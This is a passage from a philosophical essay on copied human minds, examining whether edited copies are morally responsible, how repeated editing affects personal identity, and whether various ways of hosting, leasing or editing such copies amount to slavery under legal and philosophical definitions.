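Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions in every case. He approves of his desire to kill White, he would have responded to different reasons, and he sometimes lets moral reasons restrain him. Pereboom specifies that the scientists use the smallest push that will work, which is meant to show that Plum's desire isn't irresistible. Suppose the push is 15 units of selfishness. If a journal had just accepted one of Plum's papers, the scientists would have needed 16, so the same push would have failed and White would have lived.

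Pereboom expects most people to think that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He sees no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. He also concludes that nobody is responsible for an action if factors beyond their control determined it.

Whether or not this argument works, the company's lawyer has no reason to rank copied minds below the people who run them. If it works, then in a deterministic world the translator isn't responsible for accepting the novel, but the administrator isn't responsible for editing her either, and nor is anyone on the company's board. If it fails, either the translator was responsible on Tuesday after all, or something about being edited excuses her. That excuse would cover only choices that came from the edit, so copies that nobody has edited would be as responsible as anyone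 else.

McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, replies to Pereboom by taking the cases in reverse order. Plum in the fourth case feels remorse and resentment, had a normal moral education and could be anyone's colleague. An open-minded person shouldn't start by assuming either that he is responsible or that he isn't. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, the same uncertainty should apply to the first. McKenna calls this a hard-line reply because it resists the natural judgment that Plum in the first case isn't responsible. He claims to have shown only that it isn't clear this Plum lacks responsibility, not that he has it.

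McKenna also points to cases where events changed real people without their permission. Religious conversion or the birth of a child can transform someone's values, and we usually still hold them responsible. He describes a woman, Ann, who watched a parent die slowly during the early days of chemotherapy. She grew up determined not to waste her life, and she regards that history as a source of her freedom. Pereboom accepts that examples like Ann count against his view, but he thinks the manipulation cases count for more. He also says his argument cannot force a compatibilist to agree.

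The philosopher Alfred Mele objects that people like Ann usually have a chance to accept or reject what has happened to them. McKenna thinks some don't. The disagreement matters for the translator because her owner decides whether she gets this chance. If she lives with her new love of prizes for a year, argues about it with friends and still has it, it seems reasonable to call it hers. But if the administrator resets her every evening to the moment after the edit, she never has more than a day to consider the change.

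### The history of a value

Many compatibilists would rather excuse the edited translator and explain why ordinary people are different. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe two of Mele's examples that suggest how. Chuck worked hard to become someone who could torture animals wholeheartedly, and he now enjoys killing people. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists replaces her values with Chuck's while she sleeps, leaving her memories intact. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour, sees no good reason not to, and does it. Sally and Chuck now have the same values, but many people would blame only Chuck.

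The translator could have a colleague who trained himself over many years not to care about accuracy. If the administrator installs the colleague's values in her overnight, both may mistranslate the same safety leaflet. It seems fair to blame him but not her, and the obvious explanation is that he made himself careless.

On one group of theories, Sally isn't responsible because her new values bypassed her ability to consider and reject them. On another, she isn't responsible because the psychologists used her for their own purposes. Philosophers try to decide between these with cases that have no manipulator. In one, a strange electromagnetic storm changes a woman called Natalie in the same way the psychologists changed Sally. For a copied mind, a faulty memory chip could do the same. If the excuse requires a manipulator, the translator has an excuse after an edit but not after a hardware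 fault that changes the same numbers. This seems wrong, since she had no more say in one than in the other. De Marco argues that such cases give people who hold the bypassing view no reason to abandon it.

Theories that base responsibility on a person's history have an unusual problem with copies. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) agrees with Mele that responsibility depends on the past, but favours a positive condition over a negative one. A negative condition requires only that nothing of the wrong kind has happened, such as a secret edit. A positive condition requires that something of the right kind has happened, such as the person having come to accept her way of making decisions as her own. A copy of the translator that started running this morning remembers coming to accept hers at nineteen, but the original did that. If the original's past doesn't count,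 no copy meets a positive condition on its first day, even if nobody has tampered with it. Counting the original's past seems more sensible, because that past explains the copy's values just as it explained the original's.

### Control before the mind exists

The bypassing view doesn't help with someone whose whole life follows another person's plan. Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state and laws of her deterministic universe, and uses this knowledge to create a zygote (a fertilised egg) that will grow into Ernie, a man who will bring about the event. She never intervenes again, and Ernie grows up mentally healthy, self-controlled and good at thinking things through.

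Fischer explains in *Zygote Argument Remixed* that Mele builds his "zygote argument" on this story. The first premise is that Ernie is neither free nor responsible, because of how his zygote came about. The second is that, in a deterministic universe, nothing relevant distinguishes his zygote from anyone else's. If both premises are true, determinism rules out freedom and responsibility for everyone. Mele doesn't take a side on whether compatibilism is true.

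An owner of copied minds could do something like this without a goddess's powers. He could run a hundred copies for three simulated weeks, each with different noise and a different first morning, and find one that chooses to translate the novel. If he then replayed those three weeks exactly, that copy would make the same choice again without his editing its mind.

Fischer thinks compatibilists can answer Mele, and McKenna says Fischer's answer is much like his own answer to Pereboom. Compatibilists can start with an ordinary child in a deterministic universe, leave open whether he will grow up to be responsible, and then ask why a goddess's plans should make a difference when he will have the same abilities either way. This is more convincing for Ernie than for the first Plum, because nobody ever interferes with Ernie's thinking. It is also convincing for the replayed translator. Her reasons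 still explain what she does, and the owner could predict it only because a mind exactly like hers had already thought it through.

A copy's owner has less standing to blame her than other people do. De Marco and Cyr describe a variation by the philosopher Patrick Todd, in which God creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will commit a murder, and then blames him for it. Even people who think Ernie deserves blame may feel that God is in no position to blame him. Todd takes this as evidence against compatibilism, but his critics think that God's part in the murder is enough to explain the feeling. Similarly, a company that replays a copy knowing that she will miss a deadline has little standing to punish her for missing it.

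### Control used continually

In the 2001 version of Pereboom's first case, the neuroscientists produced every one of Plum's states, moment by moment. Several critics, including Demetriou in *The Soft-line Solution*, thought this bypassed Plum's agency altogether, so that he wasn't doing anything he could be responsible for. Pereboom later replaced the constant control with a single press of a button, partly to avoid this objection. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that direct manipulation still undermines Plum's ability to act intentionally, as well as his freedom.

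The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined something similar in 1963. A physiologist presses different buttons to make a man want to raise his hand, to kick, and eventually to pull a trigger. The man does exactly what he wishes, but Taylor calls him a puppet. If the administrator writes the translator's wishes in this way all day, the translator isn't governing herself that day. The lawyer's argument is most plausible in this case.

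It is hard to say what makes her a puppet, because the company's computer writes every one of her states, thousands of times a second, even when nobody is interfering with her. McKenna suggests that the manipulation of the 2001 Plum might constitute his agency rather than replace it. Suppose the administrator turned off the automatic updates and worked out each state by hand, following the translator's rules. He would be doing the computer's job slowly, and her next thought would still depend on her last one. She becomes a puppet only when her next state depends instead on what he wants. A practical test is whether better reasons could have changed her mind. She is still taking part in the decision if a phone call from her sister would have made her refuse the novel, but not if the administrator would have corrected for the call.

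How often an operator intervenes may therefore matter less than how reliably the operator does so when she tries to resist. An operator who steps in twice a year, whenever she is about to refuse something important, might leave her with less say in her own life than one who adjusts her mood every hour.

### Responsibility and moral standing

Even if the lawyer shows that the edited translator is responsible for nothing she does, it wouldn't follow that the company may do whatever it likes to her. A newborn baby isn't responsible for anything, but burning it with a cigarette wrongs it. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint isn't to blame for the loss, and she is one of the robber's victims. The terror felt by the man with Parkinson's disease came from the surgeons' electrode and not from any value of his, but it would still have been monstrous for them to leave the current on for fun.

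The same is true in the philosophers' stories. The neuroscientists have done something terrible to Plum as well as to White, who is dead, and the psychologists who turned Sally into a killer have wronged her as well as her neighbour. Taking away someone's control over her own decisions can't show that she was never someone who could be wronged.

According to De Marco and Cyr, Fischer suggests that we hesitate to hold manipulated people responsible because they lack autonomy, or self-government, but he thinks responsibility doesn't require it. If he is right, Beth could be to blame for breaking a promise in order to study, even though her professor had taken over part of her life.

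The lawyer can reply that the example of babies doesn't settle what standing an adult has. Babies are moral patients, as dogs are, but nobody lets them sign contracts or refuse medical treatment. On one very influential view, an ordinary adult's standing does depend on self-government. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that autonomy is the basis of the dignity of every rational being. He used "autonomy" to mean the ability of a rational will to give itself the moral law, rather than simply follow its strongest desire. On this view, respecting an adult means respecting her as the author of her decisions. The lawyer can then argue that if the administrator is the author of the translator's decisions, the translator has no autonomy to respect.

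This objection explains why an adult's refusal matters in a way that a dog's reluctance doesn't. But Kant thought that people who give in to their desires, and even vicious people, are still owed respect, so he can't have meant that people have dignity only while they are governing themselves. For him, dignity depends on having the capacity to govern oneself, and a capacity can survive when something prevents its use. A pianist in handcuffs still has the ability to play, whereas a pianist with severe nerve damage may have lost it.

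Some kinds of control don't destroy a person's capacity to govern herself. If the administrator bypasses the translator's brain and types through her simulated fingers, she can still think about the novel and hate it. If he dictates her wishes for an afternoon and then stops, she can govern herself again that evening. In either case, a Kantian has no more reason to deny her personhood than that of someone under hypnosis. It doesn't help the lawyer to say that a real capacity for self-government is one nobody else can switch off, because an anaesthetist can switch off anyone's.

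But the administrator might permanently remove whatever allows the translator to weigh reasons at all. A strict Kantian may have to accept that the remaining mind is no longer a person, only a moral patient. It seems safer to count someone as a person if they would regain this ability as soon as the interference stopped, without having to grow or relearn anything, than to count every being that could ever acquire it. The broader test would include babies, but it would probably also include a scan that nobody has ever run, which is a lot to claim for a stored file. The narrower test covers the translator under every kind of control except permanent removal. Permanent removal is no defence for the company either, since it had a person in its care and destroyed the part of her that made her one.

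### Identity under repeated editing

This answer assumes the translator will still exist when the interference stops. Suppose the administrator rewrites some of her values every night to suit the next day's book. After a year, she no longer cares about anything she cared about at the start. De Marco and Cyr note that some philosophers doubt whether Sally is the same person after even one such night, though others, including Mele, argue that she can be.

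The best-known answer to this kind of question traces a person's survival through her psychology. Derek Parfit gave a detailed version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people at different times are connected if, for example, the later one remembers what the earlier one did, carries out her intentions or still has her beliefs and character. They are strongly connected if they have at least half as many of these connections as almost anyone has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. You may remember almost nothing of being six, but you are continuous with your six-year-old self because you have been strongly connected from each day to the next since then.

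If each night's editing removes a random tenth of her remaining connections, she keeps 90% from one day to the next, well above the half that Parfit requires. After a week she keeps 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of her connections to the translator of the first evening, and after thirty nights about 4%. The chain never breaks, so on Parfit's account the same person survives the whole month. Removing 60% in one night would break it. On this account, a company could avoid ending anyone's existence just by spreading the edits over a month. That seems strange, but people change gradually in ordinary life too, and most of us would rather become someone our younger self wouldn't recognise that way than overnight.

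If the administrator changes only her values and leaves her memories alone, as the psychologists did with Sally, she probably keeps most of her psychological connections to her earlier self, even after a big edit. She remembers every book she has translated and is puzzled by her former opinions of them. In that case the edit has one victim, who has to live with having been used.

The hardest case is a mind that someone edits every hour, changing more than half of its memories, intentions and values. By Parfit's standard, each edit breaks the chain of psychological connections that makes someone the same person over time, so 24 different individuals exist each day. Each lasts long enough to feel fear and perhaps to start a letter that the next won't remember starting.

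A thought experiment that Bernard Williams published in 1970 could still be used to argue that there is only one victim. He asked readers to imagine that someone will torture them tomorrow, but will first wipe their memories and give them a different character. Most people would still be afraid, and the wiping might even make the fear worse. This suggests that we expect to feel the pain ourselves, whatever happens to our psychology. But Williams's victim keeps the same living body and brain, which makes it natural to think that one person is there throughout. The translator has no lasting body of quite this kind. The company can move her program between servers every hour, and few people would say that the server is the one who suffers.

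The hourly minds may be victims even if none of them lasts long enough to have a plan for the company to frustrate. A mind can feel ten seconds of terror without having a plan, as a baby can, and that feeling shouldn't be ignored. The lack of plans could still be a reason to deny that the hourly minds are full persons, particularly if the edits come so often that none of them can finish weighing a decision.

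The number of individuals hardly matters for pain, since 1,000 hours of distress add up to the same amount whether the hourly minds are one individual or a thousand. It matters more for other questions. If every edit ends someone's existence, the company may be doing something like killing 24 times a day, whereas if one individual survives them all, it is doing something closer to repeated assault. The company can apologise to a survivor, but it can't compensate a mind that existed for only an hour. If each edit does end someone's existence, the company also can't fairly punish one mind for what an earlier one wrote, and a contract in which the translator agreed to the editing would bind only the mind that signed it, which no longer exists.

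Parfit thought that such questions sometimes have no answer beyond the facts we already know. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start another with the same name. We can know everything that happened, and there may still be no fact about whether it is the same club. Copying makes such cases routine. If the administrator starts two copies from last night's file, both are continuous with last night's translator, but they can't both be her, since there are two of them. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity matters more than identity. On that view, the company should ask how much of each mind carries on into the next, and need not decide exactly how many people there have been.

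The translator as she was before the first edit is also a victim, however we count the hourly minds. She had books to finish, and the company stopped her from continuing as herself. If it still has the file from that evening, it could start her again, and she would have lost only the time in between. If it has deleted the file, nobody now matches her description, and that is part of what the company did to her.

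## When control amounts to slavery

An administrator who edits the translator once has wronged her but has not necessarily enslaved her, because slavery is usually a lasting relation. Lawyers, sociologists, philosophers and economists define slavery differently. All their definitions cover slavery on a cotton plantation, but only some would cover certain ways of keeping copied minds.

The definitions concern persons, so suppose from here on that the translator is one and not only a moral patient.

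### The powers of an owner

The main definition of slavery in international law comes from the 1926 Slavery Convention. Under it, a slave is someone over whom another party exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". Later treaties, including the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court, repeat this definition in substance, as Allain explains in *Slavery Convention*.

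Allain (2007) argues that the definition still applies now that states no longer recognise property in human beings, because its phrase about ownership refers to an owner's powers and not to ownership itself. Courts have agreed. In 2016 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in a case about workers on a Brazilian ranch, held that the definition covers slavery in fact as well as in law. So a thief who runs the translator at home could be a slaveholder, and the company couldn't escape the definition by calling its legal title a software licence.

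In 2012 the Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery, a group of 20 scholars and campaigners, tried to say which powers matter most. Its *Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery* treat possession as the foundation, meaning control over a person as someone might control a thing. The control must significantly deprive the person of liberty for a period that is, for them, indefinite. The controller must also intend to exploit the person by using, managing, profiting from, transferring or disposing of them. An employer who makes legitimate decisions about managing staff doesn't possess them in this sense.

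The guidelines aren't binding, but the Inter-American Court relied on them. A court in Cambodia took a similar approach in the appeal of Kaing Guek Eav, who ran a Khmer Rouge prison. Case Matrix Network quotes the court's ruling that judges should look for facts showing that the victim has become a commodity, which someone can use, exploit and finally dispose of.

### Social death

In *Slavery and Social Death*, the sociologist Orlando Patterson (1982) compared slaveholding societies from many periods, including those in a sample of 186 societies from around the world. He defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons" and denied that property is part of what makes someone a slave.

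He uses "domination" to mean one person's power over another, which in slavery is close to total and rests on force. Natally alienated people have lost every recognised claim that comes with birth, including claims on their parents, ancestors and children. American slaves lived as couples and loved their children, but the law didn't treat the couples as married or give them any say over where a child went. Dishonoured people have no public standing except through their master.

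Patterson calls the result social death, and some historians think the phrase goes too far. Brown, in *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery*, describes a woman who died on the slave ship *Hudibras* in 1786. Her fellow captives admired her as an orator and singer, and there was a disturbance when the crew forced the other women below deck before they could see her body go into the water. Patterson accepts that slaves had strong ties to each other, and claims only that nobody in power treated those ties as legitimate or binding. By this standard, the translator could speak to her husband every Sunday and still be natally alienated, if the company could stop the calls and the law considered him a widower.

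Copied minds could easily end up in this position without anyone planning it. No current law recognizes a copy as anyone's wife or daughter. Patterson also cites a study by Ali Abd Elwahed, who found that slavery generally began as a substitute for death in war, as punishment or from starvation. The master spared the slave's life for as long as the slave obeyed. A company that runs a dead woman's copy, and will delete her if she stops working, offers much the same bargain.

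### Living under a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit approaches slavery through the idea of freedom. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), he describes what it is like to depend on other people's decisions without recourse. He calls this domination, a word he uses more narrowly than Patterson does. Someone dominates you if they can interfere in your life more or less at will and with impunity, even if they never do. Pettit told *Persuasion* that the Romans illustrated this with a slave whose master is kind and gentle.

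A later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also called *Republicanism*, adds the example of a slave who gradually learns his master's moods. He gets better at pleasing him, so the master interferes less each year. If freedom were only the absence of interference, the slave would become freer as his flattery improved. Republicans, the name philosophers use for people who share Pettit's view, say he is better off but no freer.

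Domination comes in degrees, however, and most dominated people aren't slaves. Children depend heavily on their parents' will, and many employees depend heavily on the will of a boss they can't afford to leave. To serve as a test of slavery, Pettit's idea needs an addition. The natural one is to ask how much of a person's life the power covers, since a slave's master has power over nearly all of it.

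### Pain, actions and income

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson divides control over a person into three property rights: over their pain, their actions and their income. Most people own most of each. A conscript loses control of his actions for a while, and a taxpayer loses part of her income. When someone else owns all three, people call the worker a slave.

An owner can use these rights in several ways. Under what Hanson calls full control, the owner threatens pain to get particular actions, and the worker decides almost nothing. Under mixed control, the owner rarely causes pain, leaves the details to the worker and lets her keep some of what she earns. Under a debt arrangement, the worker chooses her own job and home but owes the owner a fixed sum or a share of her income. The owner can also sell all the rights back to the worker or her friends, as a kidnapper does for a ransom. Hanson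 regrets the wars and thefts that produced slaves, but he thinks full control is the main reason to dislike slavery itself. He does not strongly object to the milder arrangements when people choose them freely.

### Five ways to keep a copied mind

Suppose the translator might live in any of these arrangements:

- She **owns her hardware**. She bought a computer with her fees, and only she has the passwords.
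- A company **hosts** her under enforceable terms. She rents space on its server, and its staff may not read, edit, reset or duplicate her without her permission. She can move her file elsewhere whenever she likes.
- She has a **kind owner**, a retired admirer of the original's work who bought the file. The law lets him do anything to her, but he has never interfered and she spends her days as she pleases.
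- Her owner **leases** her by the month to other firms, which set her tasks and pay the owner.
- Her owner has **edited** her to love whatever book it gives her. It has never had to threaten her, and she never asks to leave.

In the last three arrangements, the law treats her as property and recognises none of her family ties. The definitions then give these answers to the question of whether she is a slave:

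| Arrangement | 1926 Convention | Patterson | Pettit | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns her hardware | No | No | No | No |
| Hosted under enforceable terms | No | No | No, if the terms really restrain the host | No |
| Kind owner | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without the worst part |
| Leased out for work | Yes | Yes, but not because of the lease | Yes | Yes, in a harsh or mild form |
| Edited to want her work | Yes | Yes, if editing counts as violence | Yes | Yes, but the three rights leave out her main loss |

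### The kind owner

The Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery would treat the admirer's purchase of the translator as possible evidence of slavery. But loss of liberty and intention to exploit also matter under its guidelines, and he seems to have neither caused the first nor had the second. A criminal court might well acquit him. The country that gave him title would be in a worse position because, as Allain points out, the Convention was meant to abolish slavery in law as well as in fact.

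Pettit's account doesn't depend on the admirer's intentions, and a real case suggests that this is an advantage. A Virginia law of 1806 required most newly freed slaves to leave the state within a year. To keep their families together, some free black people bought their wives or children and remained their legal owners. They were about as kind as owners could be, but if one of them died in debt, his creditors could claim his wife. The translator faces a similar risk, because even if her admirer never harms her, he can't guarantee that his heirs won't.

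A simple test is to ask him to sign the title over to her. If he does, he was only looking after it. If he refuses, he must want to keep some power over her, and a prosecutor could reasonably ask what he wants it for.

Hanson would agree that she is a slave, since the admirer owns all three rights. But he would see little to dislike in her situation, because nobody threatens her with pain or tells her what to do. Pettit would still object to her dependence on the admirer. The Virginia families suggest that Pettit is right, because a sale was what they had most reason to fear, and a kind owner could not protect them from it after he died.

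### The leased copy

Lending a person for profit is one of the examples in the 2012 guidelines, so the leased translator is a slave under the Convention as long as her owner possesses her. Employment agencies also lend people for profit, but their workers can resign.

Patterson would look for the difference in family ties instead. In many societies, people who fell into debt worked for a master who had as much control over them as over his slaves and could sell them. They usually served for life, since their work paid only the interest. But they kept their place in their families, and their children were almost never born into servitude. If the law recognised the translator as her mother's daughter and let the family speak for her in court, Patterson might class her with these debtors, though she would still be a slave under the Convention.

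The translator's family ties also matter because the owner can copy her. Patterson argues that slavery passed from parent to child because a slave had no claims of birth to pass on, and no one else had an interest in the child that could compete with the master's. A new copy of the translator is in the same position. If her mother or a public guardian could object on behalf of each new copy, the owner's claim to it would no longer be automatic.

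Leasing the translator also gives her a second master. In 1829 the North Carolina judge Thomas Ruffin decided that a man who had deliberately wounded a slave he was hiring had committed no crime. Ruffin wrote that a master's power must be absolute "to render the submission of the slave perfect", and his ruling gave the same power to a man who hired a slave. Owners who hired out their slaves at least wanted them back uninjured, but the translator's owner can restore her from last month's file, so he loses nothing no matter what the other firm does to her.

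Hanson would care more about the terms of the lease than about its existence. Slaves in southern American cities often paid their owners a fixed sum, a share of their earnings or both, which he compares to debt and taxation. A copy leased on such terms might choose her own clients and keep the rest of her earnings. Hanson adds that the harder it is for workers to change jobs, the more they resemble this kind of slave. The translator can change jobs only if her owner agrees.

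### The copy who wants to work

Even if the translator loves her work, that is a weak legal defence for the company that edited her. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2002 that prosecutors don't have to prove a lack of consent, because enslavement comes from the claim to own someone. Under the 2012 guidelines, attempts to give a person a new identity, for example by forcing a new religion or language on them, can also be signs of control, and rewriting a person's values goes much further.

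Pettit would point out that the company can edit her again tomorrow. She is like the slave who learned to please his master, except that the company changed what she wants instead of waiting for her to adapt.

Patterson's definition fits the edited translator less easily, because he thinks violence maintains slavery as well as creating it, and nobody has to force her to do anything. It seems fair to count the edit as violence, since it overcame her resistance more completely than a whip could have. Patterson also describes how masters used rituals, names and religion to make obedience feel like a duty, so he wouldn't treat her satisfaction as proof that she is free.

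In Hanson's terms, the company owns the rights to her pain, actions and income, but it hardly uses the first two, and she may not care about the third. But she has lost control over what she wants. Historical slaveholders could influence what slaves wanted but couldn't set it directly, so Hanson's list understandably leaves this out. For copied minds, the list should include a fourth right, over one's own values.

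Even with that addition, the definitions miss a case. Suppose the company edits her on Monday and frees her on Tuesday, giving her the file, a computer and the only passwords. She goes on translating its books for barely more than her electricity costs, because she loves them. Nobody now has any power over her, so she isn't a slave under any of the four definitions, although the company still benefits from the edit. A law against slavery would therefore not protect copied minds unless another law forbade editing them without their consent.

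### Whether every hosted mind is a slave

Pettit's account seems to count too many minds as dominated. The administrator of a hosting company can pause, read or change any mind on its server, whatever the contract says. If having that power is enough for domination, every hosted mind is dominated in nearly every part of its life, and very few copies would be free. The republican writer Joseph Priestley similarly argued in 1769 that the power by which England took one penny from the American colonists could also take their last. In the same way, an administrator who can pause the translator for a second of maintenance can also pause her permanently.

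Republicans reply that power isn't domination if something reliably controls it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree about what kind of control is needed. On one view, effective rules must bind the powerful person, and everyone concerned must know them. On another, the people subject to the power must themselves control its use. The first view requires published rules about when the host may pause someone, and a court to enforce them. The second also requires the hosted minds to have a say in the rules, perhaps by electing some of the directors.

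This is a good reply, and people already rely on something like it when they let a surgeon put them to sleep. But it depends on the rules working, and a host can hide its actions unusually well. A tenant may notice a moved chair after a landlord searches the flat, but the translator has nothing to notice if the host copies her, questions the copy for a week and deletes it. If the host questions her directly, it can reset her afterwards. If a secret copy earns the host 1,000 in a year and the court's penalty would be 50,000, breaking the contract is profitable on average when the chance of getting caught is below 2%.

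She needs more than a signature to make the terms enforceable. Outsiders could keep logs that the host can't alter, and the host could split its passwords among people with different interests so that nobody can open her file alone. Republican thinkers have long recommended similar precautions against governments, such as dividing power and giving citizens a place to challenge decisions.

The terms would also have to cover matters that ordinary tenancies don't. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* lists rights that its author proposed in 2010, including rights not to be shut down or experimented on, to see one's own code and to keep one's mental states private. The article also reports that Sandberg asked whether an emulation has a right to run at normal human speed. If the host ran the translator a thousand times more slowly, it wouldn't be pausing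 her, but ten years of her daughter's life would pass while she experienced less than four days.

A copied mind's right to leave her host is of little use if no other host will take her or she can't pay. Missing the rent would be worse for her than for a living tenant, because she would stop running rather than lose her home. Republican political philosophers worry that people who can't meet their basic needs will submit to almost any employer, so many of them want the state to provide some minimum. For a copied mind, that minimum would have to include time on a computer. Hanson suggests that poor copies could stay free by running more slowly, which would help but would also separate them from everyone they knew.

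Even the best arrangements could fail if the host's staff, the inspectors and the judges all conspired against the translator. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that republican freedom is unattainable for anyone, because a large enough group could always overpower a person and the law that protects her. If he is right, the translator is no more a slave than the rest of us. It seems more useful to ask how many people would have to cooperate to abuse her, and how likely someone would be to expose them. A well-hosted mind would pass that test, although it would still be easier to harm secretly than a living person. Owning the computer would make her safer, but she would still need to secure it against other people.

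### Whether the original can bind the copy

Suppose that before the scan, the original signed a contract with the publishing company. She promised that her copy would translate whatever the company chose, for as long as the company liked, and would accept any resets.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law shouldn't enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. Mill usually opposed interfering with an adult's choices if they harm nobody else. One reason is that people's choices are evidence of what they find desirable, or at least bearable. Another is that people generally do best when they can pursue their own good in their own way. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later choices. If we let people decide for themselves so that they can go on directing their lives, enforcing his decision defeats that purpose.

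Many choices are irreversible, such as donating a kidney or having a child, but they leave most of a person's later decisions open, whereas selling oneself leaves none. A harder case is someone who will starve unless he sells himself, as Hanson says people sometimes did in bad times. Under Mill's argument, this man could still work for a master who feeds him, but the master couldn't use the law to keep him there once he wanted to leave.

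The company's contract can't justify holding the translator as a slave, whether or not this copy is the same person as the woman who signed it. If they are the same person, she sold herself, and Mill says nobody should enforce such a contract. If they are different people, the original sold someone else, which is worse.

A more modest promise is harder to judge. Suppose the original agreed only that her copy would work for 2,000 days to pay for the scan. On one view, the copy inherits this promise. She remembers signing and meaning it, and on Parfit's account she is as continuous with the original as the original was with herself the day before. If she also wants the original's royalties and place in the family, it seems unfair for her to refuse the debts. And if copies didn't inherit debts, a swindler could cheat his creditors and then get himself scanned, and his copy would owe nothing.

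Duplication makes this view awkward. If the company starts ten copies and each inherits the whole promise of 2,000 days of work, the company gets 20,000 days. An ordinary creditor cannot multiply a debt by creating more debtors. The fairest version would probably fix the total, so that ten copies owed 200 days each and an eleventh reduced everyone's share.

The other view is that the copy is a new person who has promised nothing. On this view, she vividly remembers signing the contract, but somebody else signed it. The contract is then like one in which parents sell the labour of a daughter they haven't had yet. A supplementary treaty of 1956 comes close to describing such a contract. As Allain explains, its definition of debt bondage includes a debtor pledging the services of "a person under his control" as security for a debt, if the creditor doesn't count the fair value of the work towards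 the debt or if the work has no definite limits. A contract for 2,000 days at a fair wage might escape this definition, but one that lasted until the company was satisfied would not.

Existing law gives the company little support on either view. Contracts to do personal work generally end when the worker dies, and the scan killed the original. Heirs usually owe a dead person's debts only up to the value of what they inherit. Even when a living worker breaks a contract, courts tend to award money rather than force the worker to do the job. No court has had to apply these rules to a copy, but together they suggest a reasonable compromise. The company couldn't make the translator work, but if she took the original's royalties, it could ask her to pay for the scan out of them.

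An original can still agree to something useful in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob isn't dominating her when he refuses tonight, because he is following her instructions and she can change them by tomorrow. An original could set similar limits, for example by asking the host not to act on anything her copy demands in the first confused hours. But if the copy can never change the instructions, the host becomes more like a master than like Bob.

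The original can also authorise the first start, since nobody can ask the copy before she exists. Doctors similarly rely on a patient's written instructions while she is unconscious, then ask her once she is awake and thinking clearly. If the copied translator refuses when she wakes, the original's signature shouldn't count against her. Her agreement counts only if she had somewhere else to go and the company didn't keep restarting her until she agreed.

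An original probably couldn't fully understand what she was authorising. Mill says that we may seize a man who is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he only risks falling, and he is a competent adult, we should warn him and let him decide. The first volunteers would be closer to this second case, since nobody could tell them for certain what life as a copy would be like. That seems a good reason to warn them thoroughly, and another reason not to hold their copies to the deal.

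### Originals who own their copies

Owning a copy of yourself might seem harmless, because you are only making yourself work. Since scanning kills the original, the first people to own copies of themselves would probably be copies too. The translator could buy her own file, start a second copy from it and have that copy translate the dull half of a legal contract.

The two copies would agree about almost everything at first, but only one could go for a walk while the other finished the dull contract, and only one could delete the other. The second copy would be dominated by someone who knew exactly what frightened her. The 1926 definition of slavery does not depend on how closely an owner resembles her slave, and the Gizmodo article suggests that the law should protect minds from people who enslave their own copies.

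The translator could reply that she consented for both of them. Before the second copy started, she decided that whoever woke up as the worker would do the work, and both remember deciding it. This is better than a contract with the company, because she might have expected an even chance of waking up as either. It may be enough to make an afternoon's work fair. But if the plan is for twenty years, she is selling herself with an even chance of being the one sold, and Mill's argument applies to whichever of them becomes the worker. The second copy should be able to resign, which requires that she have her own right to a computer.

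### Who may hold, copy or delete a scan

A scan that nobody has run isn't a slave, because there is no person to enslave. Owning one is still dangerous, because whoever has the file can create a person and control her completely from her first moment.

Several parties could be the legal owner. The clinic made the images, the company may have paid for them, and the heirs have inherited everything else. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California ruled that John Moore, a leukaemia patient, did not own the cells that his doctors had removed and turned into a profitable cell line, though he could sue his doctor for hiding a financial interest. The clinic might cite this case to claim the slices of the translator's brain and the images of them. The comparison is poor, because a mind copied from those images could wake up and remember being the translator, while a cell line has no mind or memories.

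It would be better for a guardian to hold the scan, with duties to the original and to anyone who might wake up from it, and no right to profit from either. The guardian would keep it encrypted and start it only as the original had instructed. After the first start, the copy would have the best claim to decide about her file, including whether anyone may duplicate her, because she has the most to lose if someone steals it and she knows what a duplicate would wake up to.

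Deleting the only record of a paused copy is very close to killing her. If nobody has ever run the file, deleting it doesn't end a life that a copy was already living, though someone who believes that a copy continues the original might still compare it to giving up on a patient in a coma. The original's wishes should matter most in this case, and she could sensibly ask for the file to be destroyed if she couldn't trust the people who would inherit it.

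A file that several copies share is harder to deal with. Suppose ten translators started from the same scan and have lived apart for a year. One wants to destroy the scan, because a thief could use it to make a thousand people who know her secrets. Another has no recent backup, so without the scan she would lose everything if her computer failed. It seems wrong to let either decide for both. The simplest solution is to back up the second translator and then delete the old scan, but the new file would contain most of the same secrets, and the first translator would have no right to see it.

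## Building a machine servant and enslaving a human-like mind

The publishing company would avoid most of these problems if a machine that wasn't a person could translate its novels. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks this is the only kind of machine servant anyone should build, although the title of her paper defending the idea, "Robots Should Be Slaves", suggests almost the opposite.

### Servants that nobody owes anything

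In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) uses "slave" to mean a servant you own rather than a person you own. She argues that having servants is useful as long as it dehumanises nobody, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, and that it would be wrong to let people think their robots are persons. She places the main duty on the builders, who must make robots to which owners have no moral obligations.

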